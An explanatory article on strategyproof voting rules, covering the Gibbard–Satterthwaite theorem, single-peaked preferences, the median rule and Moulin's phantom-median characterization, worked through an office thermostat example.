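# Strategyproof collective choice on single-peaked and other restricted preference domains

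## Choosing one option when people can misreport their preferences

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Under almost every voting procedure, someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting what they want, and a group that relies on false reports may choose something that suits its real wishes badly. The exceptions depend on the shape of people's preferences. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each person has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. Then some procedures give everyone a say and ensure that nobody ever gains from a false report.

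Take five people who share an office and one thermostat. Their ideal temperatures are 18, 20, 21, 23 and 26 degrees. They agree that each will hand in a number and that the setting will be the average. If all five are honest, the office is at 21.6 degrees. The person who wants 26 can do better. The other four numbers add up to 82, so a report of 48 brings the total to 130 and the average to exactly 26. (Nobody wants to work at 48 degrees. The number only has to be large enough to outweigh the other four.)

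Limiting the reports weakens this trick without removing it. Suppose the form accepts only numbers from 15 to 30. The person who wants 26 can still raise the average from 21.6 to 22.4 by reporting 30. The others can exaggerate too, and the five reach an equilibrium when the people at 18, 20 and 21 all report 15 and the people at 23 and 26 both report 30. The average is then 21. No one can do better by changing their report, because the two who want it cooler already report the minimum, the two who want it warmer already report the maximum, and the fifth has exactly the temperature they want.

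Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, proved that this pattern is general. When people average numbers from a bounded range, and no group would want to change its reports together, everyone reports one end of the range or the other, except possibly people who are already getting their ideal. The researchers had 45 students play the game in groups of five for 80 rounds, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each player earned less the further the average was from their assigned point. Most reports were at an end of the scale, though a sizeable minority were not. Outcomes were on average 4.6 points from the equilibrium prediction and 8.5 points from what honest reports would have produced. The students could see one another's entries change before time ran out, which makes it easier to work out how to exaggerate than it would be with secret reports.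 Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus median voting in multi-dimensional budget allocation problems*, had people divide a budget among several projects and found that they played equilibrium strategies under the mean when those strategies were easy to identify.

Discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging, as figure skating does with its judges' marks, doesn't prevent misreporting either. In the office example, this leaves 20, 21 and 23, which average 21.3. The person at 26 can no longer raise the result by exaggerating, but the person at 23 can by reporting 30. The 30 is then discarded as the highest report, leaving 20, 21 and 26, and the average rises to 22.3. When Louis and colleagues ran their game with this trimmed mean, most reports were still at the ends of the scale.

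In 1907 the Victorian statistician Francis Galton objected to using the average when juries assess damages or committees fix a sum of money, because it gives voting power to cranks "in proportion to their crankiness". He preferred the median, the middle report. Karl Pearson recounts the objection and quotes the phrase in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*.

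### Rules and their properties

A *rule*, or social choice function, takes everyone's reported preferences and returns one option. A preference is a full ranking of the options, without ties, so the person whose favourite is 21 also ranks 20 against 23. The *preference domain* is the set of rankings we assume people could have. For the office, it might contain only rankings in which a temperature gets worse as it moves away from the person's ideal in either direction, or it might contain every possible ranking, including one that puts 18 first, 26 second and 21 last.

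*A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) gives the standard definition of manipulation. In this definition, *P*ᵢ is person *i*'s true ranking and *P*₋ᵢ is everybody else's reports. Person *i* can manipulate the rule *f* if the domain contains another ranking *P*′ᵢ such that *i*, judging by *P*ᵢ, prefers *f*(*P*′ᵢ, *P*₋ᵢ) to *f*(*P*ᵢ, *P*₋ᵢ). A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can do this at any combination of reports. This is a demanding condition, because a single counterexample violates it. Averaging works well in some offices, such as one where all five people want 21, but the report of 48 shows that the mean is not strategyproof. People facing a strategyproof rule don't have to guess what their colleagues will report.

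Strategyproofness alone is easy to achieve. A rule that always sets the thermostat to 21, whatever people report, is strategyproof. So is a *dictatorial* rule, which always picks the favourite of one fixed person, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's report has any effect. The remaining terms describe properties that such rules lack.

A rule is *onto* if every option wins at some combination of reports. The rule that always picks 21 degrees is not onto, since it never picks 22. A rule is *anonymous* if its outcome does not depend on who submitted which report. Averaging is anonymous, because the five slips of paper need no names on them, but dictatorship is not. An outcome is *efficient* if there is no other option that everyone prefers to it, and a rule is efficient if its outcomes always are. With the five ideals above, 17 degrees is inefficient because all five people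 would rather have 18, while anything from 18 to 26 is efficient because any change makes somebody worse off. A rule is *tops-only* if it uses only each person's favourite, or *peak*, from the reports. A majority vote between 20 and 24 degrees is not tops-only, because someone whose peak is 21 could prefer either.

The table shows how these terms apply to four ways of running the office, assuming that each person's satisfaction falls as the outcome moves away from their ideal in either direction.

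| Rule | Strategyproof | Dictatorial | Onto | Anonymous | Efficient | Tops-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the reports | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One named colleague's favourite | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Always 21 degrees | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority vote between 20 and 24 | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

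Ideally, a rule would be strategyproof and onto without being dictatorial. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this is impossible when there are at least three options and people may have any preferences. More precisely, a deterministic rule that accepts every combination of strict rankings and has at least three possible outcomes is strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets their favourite among the options that can win. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the common textbook version, for onto rules with more than two options.

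Redesigning the ballot, for example to collect scores or grades instead of rankings, does not avoid the problem. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the result from a broader theorem about any procedure in which people choose actions and the actions determine an outcome. Only trivial procedures of this kind guarantee every participant, whatever their preferences, an action that is best regardless of what the others do.

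The theorem needs all three of its premises. With only two possible outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option win. If the rule can be random, the office can draw one of the five names from a hat and set the temperature to that person's ideal. Nobody gains by lying, and the expected temperature is 21.6 degrees, the average of the five true ideals, although on any given day the office may be at 18 or at 26. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) recounts Gibbard's 1977 result that any strategyproof and efficient randomized rule must be a lottery over dictators, as this draw is.

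That leaves the premise that every ranking is possible. A restricted preference domain gives up this premise and keeps the other two.

A proof for two people, Ana and Ben, based on an argument of Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, shows where the premise is used. The proof starts with a strategyproof, onto rule with three or more options. With Ana's report fixed, Ben's menu is the set of options he can bring about by varying his own report. Ben must always get his favourite from the menu, because otherwise he would submit whichever report produces it.

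1. Ana's favourite, *x*, is always on the menu. Since the rule is onto, *x* wins at some pair of reports. If Ana now swaps her half of the pair for her true ranking, *x* must still win, or she would gain by swapping back.
2. The menu depends only on Ana's favourite. Suppose two of her possible rankings both have *x* on top, but only the first leaves *z* on the menu. Let Ben rank *z* first and *x* second. With the first ranking Ana gets *z*. By reporting the second she would get *x*, her favourite.
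3. The menu contains either *x* alone or every option. Suppose it contains *x* and *y* but not *z*. Let Ana rank *x* first and *z* above *y*, and let Ben rank *z* first and *y* second. Ben takes *y*. Had Ana named *z* as her favourite, *z* would have been on the menu, Ben would have taken it, and Ana would have been better off.
4. The answer in step 3 is the same for all of Ana's favourites. Suppose the menu is *x* alone when she names *x*, but everything when she names *y*. Let her true ranking have *y* first and *x* above *z*, and let Ben want *z*. He gets it, and Ana would have done better to name *x*.

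Ana is a dictator if the menu always contains only her favourite option, and Ben is a dictator if it always contains every option. The result extends to larger groups by induction.

Step 3 requires that Ana be able to rank *x* first and *z* above *y* for any three options. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are office temperatures of 20, 21 and 23 degrees. If Ana's ideal is 20 and she likes the office less the warmer it gets above that, she cannot prefer 23 to 21. The step therefore fails when the domain excludes rankings that put 20 first and 23 above 21. This removes the known obstacle to a good rule, but doesn't prove that one exists.

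### Single-peaked preferences

The condition that removes those rankings comes from the economist Duncan Black, who published it in 1948, and Kenneth Arrow, who used it in a 1951 book. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) describes Arrow's discovery as independent, but *Duncan Black and group decision-making* (Igersheim, 2025) reconstructs a priority dispute between the two that an earlier historian had called "bitter and unresolved".

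The condition that everyone's preferences fall away from a single peak was appealing largely because it prevents majority votes from cycling. Suppose three people rank the temperatures 18, 21 and 26. From best to worst, the first person's ranking is 18, 21, 26, the second's is 21, 26, 18, and the third's is 26, 18, 21. Two of the three prefer 18 to 21, two prefer 21 to 26, and two prefer 26 to 18, so each temperature loses a majority vote to another. The third person violates the condition by preferring both extremes to the middle.

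Formally, let ◁ be the order of the options along the line, so that *a* ◁ *b* means that *a* lies to the left of *b*. A ranking ≻ with peak *t* is *single-peaked* on ◁ if, for all options *a* and *b*,

*t* ◁ *b* ◁ *a* or *a* ◁ *b* ◁ *t* implies *b* ≻ *a*.

A person prefers *b* to *a* whenever *b* lies between their peak and *a*. The line must be the same for everybody, though the peaks may differ. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent. It would be surprising if this politician preferred 70 per cent to 40.

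The definition restricts only how a person ranks options on the same side of their peak. Someone whose ideal temperature is 21 degrees may rank 20 and 26 in either order. A person who feels the cold badly may prefer 26, even though it is five degrees from their ideal and 20 is only one degree away, and still have single-peaked preferences. Distance in degrees matters only because it determines the order of the options.

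Nor does the peak have to lie in the interior. Somebody who always wants the office warmer has a preference that rises all the way along the line, and somebody who always wants it cooler has one that falls all the way. Both are single-peaked, with the peak at an end. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, write these two cases into their definition alongside the one in which preference first rises and then falls. What the condition excludes is a dip with something better on each side of it. (Preferences with one worst point, improving in both directions, are called single-dipped.)

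Of the *m*! strict rankings of *m* options, 2^(*m*−1) are single-peaked on a given line. Lackner and Lackner count them by starting from the bottom. The option in last place must be one of the two ends of the line, because any interior option is either the peak or lies between the peak and an end, and so ranks above that end. Once that option is removed, the next-to-last must be one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until only the peak is left. This gives two choices at each of *m* − 1 steps. For the five temperatures 18, 20, 21, 23 and 26, 16 of the 120 rankings are single-peaked. One of them has its peak at 18, four at 20, six at 21, four at 23 and one at 26. With ten options, 512 of the 3,628,800 rankings are single-peaked, or about one in 7,000.

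If each of the five colleagues ranked the five temperatures at random, the chance that all five rankings would be single-peaked on the temperature scale would be about one in 24,000. Assuming single-peaked preferences is therefore a substantial claim about what people want. The claim is plausible for temperatures and tax rates because there is an obvious reason for it, but it needs evidence when there is no such reason.

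A ranking is single-peaked on a given line if and only if, for every option, the options the person likes at least as much as that one form an unbroken interval of the line. This is simple to check by going down the ranking from the top.

For the ranking 21 ≻ 23 ≻ 20 ≻ 26 ≻ 18, the sets are {21}, {21, 23}, {20, 21, 23}, {20, 21, 23, 26}, and all five temperatures. None has a gap, so the ranking passes. The ranking 21 ≻ 26 ≻ 23 ≻ 20 ≻ 18 fails because its second set, {21, 26}, skips 23.

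A ranking passes the test exactly when it is single-peaked. If all the sets are intervals and *b* lies between the peak and *a*, then the set of options at least as good as *a* contains both the peak and *a*, so it also contains *b*, and *b* beats *a*. Conversely, suppose the ranking is single-peaked but the set for some option *c* has a gap at *e*, with members on both sides. The peak lies on one side of *e*. Let *f* be a member on the other side. Then *e* lies between the peak and *f*, so the ranking puts *e* above *f*, and *e* must be in the set, which is a contradiction. Elkind and colleagues also prove an equivalent test that is quicker by hand, which is that in every run of three neighbouring options, the middle one is never worse than both of the others. The failing ranking violates this condition at the run 21, 23, 26.

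Whether a ranking is single-peaked depends on how the options are ordered on the line. Moving 23 to the far side of 26, so that the options run 18, 20, 21, 26, 23, makes the ranking that failed earlier single-peaked. Temperatures have a natural order, but the right order of political candidates, or of policies that differ in several ways, is often debatable. Elkind and colleagues therefore distinguish between asking whether a group's rankings are single-peaked on a line that everyone knows beforehand and asking whether some line would make them all single-peaked. Fixing the line beforehand is more natural for honest reporting, because if the rule had to infer the line from the ballots, a false ballot could change it.

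Once the line is fixed, people's true preferences and any false ones they might report must all be single-peaked on it. A rule that asked for full rankings would therefore have to reject any ranking that isn't single-peaked. A tops-only rule avoids this problem because each person needs to submit only one point on the line, and every point is the peak of some single-peaked preference. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) sets up its voting model this way.

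## The median rule and why misreporting does not pay

Suppose the five colleagues set the thermostat to the middle report instead of the average, as Galton recommended. Their honest reports are 18, 20, 21, 23 and 26, so they set it to 21.

The person who wants 26 would like the office warmer, but writing any other number above 21, such as 30 or 48, changes nothing, because 21 is still the third number from the bottom. Writing a number below 21 makes the office cooler. With 19, for example, the five numbers are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 23, and the temperature falls to 20. The person who wants 23 can likewise only leave the temperature unchanged or lower it. For the people who want 18 and 20, writing another number below 21 changes nothing and writing one above 21 can only make the office warmer, while the person who wants 21 already has that temperature.

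This covers only one set of reports, and a strategyproof rule must leave no one able to gain by misreporting at any set. The general argument uses one person's menu of reachable outcomes, as in the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose there is an odd number of people, *n* = 2*k* + 1, and sort the reports of everyone but one person as *q*₁ ≤ *q*₂ ≤ … ≤ *q*₂ₖ. If the remaining person reports a number between *q*ₖ and *q*ₖ₊₁, that number is the median. Any lower report gives *q*ₖ, and any higher report gives *q*ₖ₊₁. The person's menu is therefore the interval from *q*ₖ to *q*ₖ₊₁.

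A person who reports honestly gets their peak if it is on the menu. If their peak is above the menu, they get *q*ₖ₊₁, the top end. Every other option on the menu is further below the peak, so a person with single-peaked preferences likes it less. The same reasoning applies to a peak below the menu. This holds whether or not the other reports are true, so nobody can gain by misreporting.

In the office, the menu runs from 20 to 21 for the people who want 23 and 26, from 21 to 23 for those who want 18 and 20, and from 20 to 23 for the one who wants 21. The proof requires single-peaked preferences, but it never compares two options on opposite sides of a peak. If the person who likes 26 best ranked 18 second, because a thick jumper would make it comfortable, followed by 20, 21 and 23, they could report 18, move the outcome from 21 to 20, and be better off.

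With an even number of people there are two middle reports. If the colleague who wants 21 moves to another office, the remaining peaks are 18, 20, 23 and 26. The usual convention is to average the middle two, which gives 21.5, but then the person who wants 23 can report 26 and get exactly 23. Always taking the lower of the two, or always the upper, avoids this. The lower one is 20, which is also the ordinary median once someone adds a fifth slip that permanently reads 15, the bottom of the scale. The proof for odd numbers then applies unchanged. (A fixed ballot of this kind is a phantom, and the next section deals with what other phantoms can do.)

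### The median in majority votes

Black's median voter theorem says that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median peak beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Among five people who want 18, 20, 21, 23 and 26 degrees, the first three all prefer 21 to any warmer temperature, and the last three all prefer it to any cooler one. The same argument works for any odd number of people. Those with peaks at or below the median are a majority, and they all prefer the median to anything above it. Another majority, those with peaks at or above the median, prefer it to anything below.

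The theorem also implies that majority votes can't cycle here. If we remove the option that beats all the others from a finite list, everyone's ranking of the remaining options is still single-peaked, so one of those beats the rest. Repeating this step orders the whole list so that each option beats every option after it.

The result is slightly weaker for an even number of people. If their peaks are at 18, 20, 23 and 26, a vote between 20 and 23 ties two to two. Both are therefore unbeaten, but neither beats every alternative.

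Political scientists mostly use the theorem to predict candidates' positions. If two candidates care only about winning, and voters choose the one closer to them, both candidates have a reason to adopt the median voter's position. The case for using the median as the office's rule does not depend on these assumptions about how candidates behave.

### Coalitions

A group can't make all its members better off by misreporting together, either. The two colleagues who want 23 and 26 can't raise the median by writing higher numbers, because both their slips are already above 21. To raise it, someone who wrote 18, 20 or 21 has to write a higher number. That person already had an office at least as warm as they wanted, so a warmer one leaves them worse off.

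The general proof works the same way. Let *m* be the median of the true peaks, and suppose a coalition pushes the outcome above *m*. If everyone with a peak at or below *m* had reported honestly, more than half the reports would be at or below *m*, and so would the outcome. So the coalition includes someone with a peak at or below *m*, and that person is worse off. Likewise, a coalition that pushes the outcome below *m* must include someone with a peak at or above *m*, who is worse off. Every coalition that changes the outcome therefore harms at least one of its members, so the rule is *group strategyproof*, meaning that no coalition can make all its members better off by misreporting.

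The argument assumes that people do not pay each other. If the person who wants 26 pays the person who wants 21 to write 23, the office is set to 23 degrees and both may be content.

On a line, every strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences is also group strategyproof. In *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) ask how much of this protection against coalitions remains when preferences are unrestricted. They consider a coalition whose members know each other's preferences but know nothing about how anyone else will vote. The coalition can only compare the outcomes possible if it is honest with those possible if it lies. A lie is an *obvious group manipulation* if honesty could lead to an outcome that every member likes less than every outcome possible under the lie, or if the lie could lead to an outcome that every member prefers to every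 outcome possible under honesty.

For an odd number of voters *n*, they proved that the median is safe from obvious manipulation by coalitions of up to (*n* − 1)/2 people, or two people in the office. Whatever two colleagues report, the other three can still bring about any temperature, so the pair can't rule any out, but three colleagues can. Suppose the heating rattles unbearably at exactly 21 degrees, so three people whose favourites are 18, 26 and 26 all rank 21 last. If they are honest, the other two can produce 21 by both reporting it. If all three report 26, the office will be at 26 whatever the others do, which they all prefer to 21.

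When there are at least four options, no other non-dictatorial generalized median rule protects larger coalitions than the median rule does. But plurality voting, in which the option ranked first by the most voters wins, protects coalitions of the same size. By this measure, the median's advantage over plurality depends on preferences being single-peaked.

Freedom from obvious manipulation is also much weaker than strategyproofness, even on a line. Arribillaga and colleagues give an example of a rule for an odd number of voters and three options in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. The rule picks *c* if every voter's peak is *c*, picks *a* if an odd number of voters have their peak at *a*, and otherwise picks *b*. No coalition has an obvious manipulation. Yet if two voters have their peak at *a* and the rest at *b*, the outcome is *b*, and either of the two can get *a* by reporting *b* as their peak.

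### Equilibria in which everyone misreports

Suppose all five colleagues write 30. The office is then set to 30 degrees, though all five would prefer 26. None of them can change this alone, because the other four slips keep the median at 30. The five false reports therefore form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the other four. The same is true if everybody writes 15, or any other number. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that honesty is always a best reply but not that it is the only one.

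*Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato 2007) proposes a stricter requirement that excludes such cases. A procedure *securely implements* a rule if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, those strategies produce the rule's outcome, and every Nash equilibrium produces that outcome too. The paper proves that a rule can meet this requirement exactly when it is strategyproof and has the rectangular property. This property applies to any set of true preferences and any set of false reports. If each person would be neither better nor worse off after switching alone from the false report to the truth, the false reports must lead to the same outcome as the true ones. The median fails this test in the office. When all five slips are at 30, the median stays at 30 if any one person switches to the truth, but five honest slips give 21.

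Using a different procedure can't fix this. Saijo and colleagues showed that if any procedure securely implements a rule, then asking people for their preferences does too. They also proved that for single-peaked preferences without payments, every securely implementable rule has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the outcomes the rule can produce. If rules can approve several outcomes at once, a few others become securely implementable, such as giving everyone a veto in favour of the status quo, but these are inefficient.

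One could instead require only that all equilibria be good, even if honesty isn't always a best reply. A rule can meet this weaker goal only if it is Maskin monotonic, meaning that a chosen outcome stays chosen as long as it doesn't fall relative to any other option in anyone's ranking. The median rule is Maskin monotonic, which follows from a theorem in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference* (Berga and Moreno, 2007). But people would then have to predict what their colleagues will do, and avoiding that was a large part of the reason for wanting a strategyproof rule.

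How much the bad equilibria matter depends on whether people would end up in one. Writing 30 is never better than honesty for any of the five, and it is sometimes worse. If the person who wants 18 writes 30 while the other four are honest, the office goes to 23 instead of 21. Anyone who doubts even slightly that the others will all write 30 therefore has a reason to tell the truth. However, Saijo and colleagues cite laboratory studies of other strategyproof procedures, second-price auctions and the pivotal mechanism for public projects, in which very few participants revealed their true valuations. These studies are a reason for caution about strategyproof rules in general, but they did not test the median.

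### Whether people can see that honesty is best

Participants in such experiments may not realise that honesty is optimal. To follow the proof for the median, they must hold everyone else's reports fixed, compare their own options, and then repeat the comparison for every other set of reports. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a standard for procedures that require no such reasoning. Honesty is *obviously dominant* for a person if the worst outcome that could still follow from it is at least as good for them as the best outcome that could follow from any lie. A rule is *obviously strategyproof* if some procedure, in which people may move one after another, produces the rule's outcomes and makes honesty obviously dominant for everyone. *On Obvious Strategy-proofness and Single-peakedness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2019) applies this standard to choices on a line.

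Sealed slips fail this test under the median because the worst possible result of honesty is worse than the best possible result of lying. If the person who wants 26 writes 26, the office could still end up at 15, because the others might all write 15. If they write 25, it could end up at 26, because the others might all write 26.

Taking turns doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the thermostat starts at 15 and climbs one degree at a time until a majority votes to stop. If the person who wants 26 honestly votes to go on at the first step, the others may still stop it at 15. If this person votes to stop, the others might overrule them and the office might reach 26. Arribillaga and colleagues proved that no procedure avoids this problem. With more than two voters, majority voting isn't obviously strategyproof even when there are only two options. The first person to have a real choice can't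 force either option, so both remain possible whatever that person does.

The climbing thermostat becomes obviously strategyproof if it stops as soon as any one person says stop. Someone whose ideal is still higher lets it climb, because the worst that can follow is that somebody else stops it where it is, which is the same result as stopping it themselves. Someone whose ideal it has just reached says stop and gets their favourite. This procedure selects the lowest peak, and a descending thermostat selects the highest. The only other anonymous and onto rules that Arribillaga and colleagues found to be obviously strategyproof have a fixed default. If the default is 21, the office stays at 21 when there are peaks on both sides of it or at 21 itself. If every peak is above 21, the lowest one is chosen, and if every peak is below 21, the highest one is chosen.

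These rules are also safe from manipulation by coalitions in the same strong sense. In *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025) define a group version of Li's standard and show that every obviously strategyproof rule meets this version too.

Meeting this standard requires large sacrifices. Selecting the lowest peak puts the office at 18, although four of the five would prefer 20. A fixed default gives the colleagues little influence whenever they disagree about which side of it to be on. The standard is also severe, since honesty must look at least as good as lying even to someone who expects the worst possible result from honesty and the best possible result from lying. A rule can fail it and still be easy to explain. Under the median, a colleague only needs to hear that exaggerating on their own side of the result does nothing and that crossing to the other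 side moves the result away from them. Whether people believe this and act on it is an empirical question.

### Strength of preference

Suppose three people have their peaks at 0 and two have theirs at 10. The median is 0 and the mean is 4. The median would still be 0 if the three barely cared and the two cared a great deal, or if the two had their peaks at 100. The median depends on which side of it people's peaks lie, not on how far away the peaks are or how much people care.

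Whether this is a serious loss depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance. If it is proportional to distance, at the same rate for everybody, the median is the best choice because it minimises the total. In the example, the distances add up to 20 at the median and 24 at the mean. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the total is 200 at the median and 120 at the mean, so the mean is much better. Neither formula accounts for a colleague with a medical condition that makes a cold office dangerous.

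The median also removes the gain from exaggeration, because it does not depend on how far above or below it each report lies. Averaging rewarded exaggeration because every extra degree on a slip moved the result. Any tops-only rule that is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences must ignore this distance too. Suppose the outcome is *m* when someone reports a peak *p* above it, and that raising the report to *p*′ would change the outcome to *m*′.

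- If *m*′ lies between *m* and *p*, or at *p* itself, a person whose true peak is *p* gains by reporting *p*′.
- If *m*′ lies above *p*, some people with peak *p* still prefer it to *m*, and they too gain by reporting *p*′.
- If *m*′ lies below *m*, a person whose true peak is *p*′ gains by reporting *p*.

Each case gives somebody a reason to lie, so the outcome must stay at *m*.

Saijo and colleagues show that secure implementation becomes possible for single-peaked preferences if people can pay or receive money and each person's dissatisfaction, measured in money, is a known function of the distance from their peak. If each colleague's discomfort is worth one euro per squared degree, the mean minimises total discomfort. The office sets the thermostat to the mean and charges each person for the discomfort that this setting causes the other four, according to their reports. When everyone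 is honest, the person who wants 26 pays €17.84 and bears discomfort worth €19.36. Writing 48 would still bring the office to 26 degrees and remove that discomfort, but the charge would rise to €134.

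## Moulin's theorem: all the strategyproof rules on a line

The median became strategyproof for the four people in the office once somebody added a slip that always read 15. A slip reading 19, or three extra slips, would also have worked, because each person takes the other slips as given, whether or not a colleague wrote them. A designer can therefore add any fixed ballots, called *phantoms*, that make the total odd, and take the median of all the ballots. Hervé Moulin (1980) proved in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* that this method yields every anonymous and tops-only strategyproof rule on a line.

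His three results concern *n* people with peaks *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, who may have any single-peaked preferences.

1. A tops-only rule is strategyproof and anonymous if and only if there are *n* + 1 phantoms *b*₀, …, *b*ₙ such that the outcome is always the median of *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *b*₀, …, *b*ₙ.
2. A tops-only rule is strategyproof, anonymous and efficient if and only if there are *n* − 1 phantoms *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ₋₁ such that the outcome is always the median of *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ₋₁.
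3. A tops-only rule is strategyproof if and only if there is a parameter *a*(*S*) for every group *S* of people such that the outcome is always the minimum, over all groups *S*, of the larger of *a*(*S*) and the highest peak in *S*.

Moulin took the whole real line as the set of options. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved that the results hold for any set of at least two points on it, so they cover a thermostat with whole degrees or a list of five grades. A phantom may sit at any option or at either end of the scale. (If the scale has no end, phantoms can sit at infinity, as long as those in the first result don't all sit at the same one.)

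Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have peaks at 2, 5 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Phantoms | All the numbers in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0, 2, 5, 9, 10 | 5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 2, 5, 9 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 4 |
| 7, 7, 7 and 7 | 2, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 9 | 7 |

Phantoms at 0 and 10 cancel each other and leave the ordinary median. Two phantoms at 0 make the rule choose the lowest peak. Phantoms at 3 and 4 pull the outcome down a little, as two extra colleagues with those peaks would. Four phantoms at 7 outnumber the three people, so the outcome is 7 whatever anybody reports. That rule is strategyproof and anonymous, but it isn't efficient, because it would still give 7 if all three wanted 2. It has *n* + 1 phantoms, and no rule with only *n* − 1 can fix the outcome regardless of the reports.

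### Status quos, quotas and tilts

The office has five people and a scale from 15 to 30, so an efficient rule has four phantoms. Putting all four at 21 gives the fixed default from the previous section, which changes only if all five people want a warmer office or all five want a cooler one. A designer who finds unanimity too strict can put two phantoms at 21 and one at each end of the scale. The outcome is the fifth of the nine peaks and phantoms in order. Three phantoms are at or below 21, so the outcome is above 21 only if at most one peak is at or below 21, which means at least four of the five people want the office warmer than 21. By the same count, the outcome is below 21 only if at least four want it cooler than 21.

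An office that wants to save energy could put three phantoms at 15 and one at 30. The outcome is then the second-lowest peak, which is 20 for the colleagues' peaks of 18, 20, 21, 23 and 26. Four people must support any increase in temperature, while two are enough to lower it.

Both examples follow from one calculation. An efficient rule's outcome is at or below a level *y* exactly when at least *n* of the peaks and phantoms are. If *m*(*y*) phantoms are at or below *y*, then at least *n* − *m*(*y*) peaks must be too. Choosing phantoms therefore amounts to choosing a quota of peaks for every point on the scale, where the quota never rises as *y* rises.

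Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2014), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, used this to connect phantoms with successive voting, a procedure that most European parliaments use. The options come up in a fixed order, and the first to get enough votes wins. Suppose the office starts at 15 degrees and works upwards, and each person votes yes when the current temperature is the best for them of those remaining. Everyone whose peak is at or below the current temperature then votes yes. If each temperature *y* needs *n* − *m*(*y*) yes votes to win, the vote stops at the phantom rule's outcome. They proved that voting this way is an equilibrium, and that successive voting with falling quotas can reproduce every rule in the family they studied.

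There are many such rules. In June 1991 the German parliament used successive voting to choose the reunited country's capital, with 658 members and four alternatives. Gershkov and colleagues count 47,698,420 anonymous strategyproof rules that would have chosen any alternative every member ranked first. Each rule corresponds to one way of placing 657 phantoms on the four alternatives.

In very large populations, one ballot has practically no influence, so every anonymous rule is individually strategyproof, including the average. *Social choice in large populations with single-peaked preferences* shows that quotas are still needed to prevent manipulation by coalitions. An anonymous rule is group strategyproof in this setting if and only if a series of votes between neighbouring options can implement it, with a quota for moving higher that never falls from one vote to the next. *Robust Voting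 Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) uses the same kind of quotas to extend phantom medians from single peaks to intervals.

With *n* + 1 phantoms, the designer can also set a floor and a ceiling, because the possible outcomes run from the lowest phantom to the highest. If all six phantoms in the office lie between 18 and 24, nobody has to work at 15 degrees. But the rule is no longer efficient, since even if all five colleagues want 15, they get the lowest phantom instead.

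### Why there are no other anonymous rules

The main step of the proof comes from the previous section's argument about strength of preference. Raising a report that is above the outcome can't change the outcome, even if the report moves to the top of the scale, and the same is true of lowering a report that is below the outcome, even to the bottom. The economists Kim Border and James Jordan studied this property, called *uncompromisingness*, in 1983.

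The proof also needs the fact that raising a report never lowers the outcome. Suppose raising a report from *r* to *s* lowered the outcome from *m* to *m*′. If *s* is at or above *m*, a person whose peak is *s* would get *m*′ by reporting honestly and the better outcome *m* by reporting *r*. If *s* is below *m*, so is *r*, and some people with a peak at *r* would prefer *m*′ to *m* and could get it by reporting *s*.

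Take any set of peaks and call the outcome *m*. If we move each peak above *m* to the top of the scale and each peak below *m* to the bottom, one at a time, the outcome stays at *m* by uncompromisingness. If nobody's peak is exactly *m*, all *n* people are now at one end or the other, and since the rule is anonymous, the outcome depends only on how many are at the top. Let *b*ₖ be the outcome when *k* people report the top and the rest report the bottom. Then *m* is *b*ₖ, where *k* is the number of people whose original peaks were above *m*.

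If *j* people have their peak at *m*, they stay there when everyone else moves. Moving them to the bottom can't raise the outcome, so *b*ₖ is at most *m*. Moving them to the top can't lower it, so *b*ₖ₊ⱼ is at least *m*. In either case, the *n* + 1 numbers *b*₀ ≤ *b*₁ ≤ … ≤ *b*ₙ determine the outcome.

Counting shows that *m* is the median of the *n* peaks and *n* + 1 phantoms. At least *n* + 1 of these numbers are at or below *m*, namely *n* − *k* peaks and the *k* + 1 phantoms from *b*₀ to *b*ₖ. At least *n* + 1 are at or above *m*, namely *k* + *j* peaks and the *n* − *k* − *j* + 1 phantoms from *b*ₖ₊ⱼ to *b*ₙ. Out of 2*n* + 1 numbers, only the median can satisfy both conditions. The argument about fixed slips at the start of this section proves the converse, that every such rule is strategyproof.

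The phantoms are therefore the outcomes the rule gives for the *n* + 1 ways of dividing the group between the two ends. For the ordinary median with five people, *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are 15 and the other three are 30, because three people at one end are a majority.

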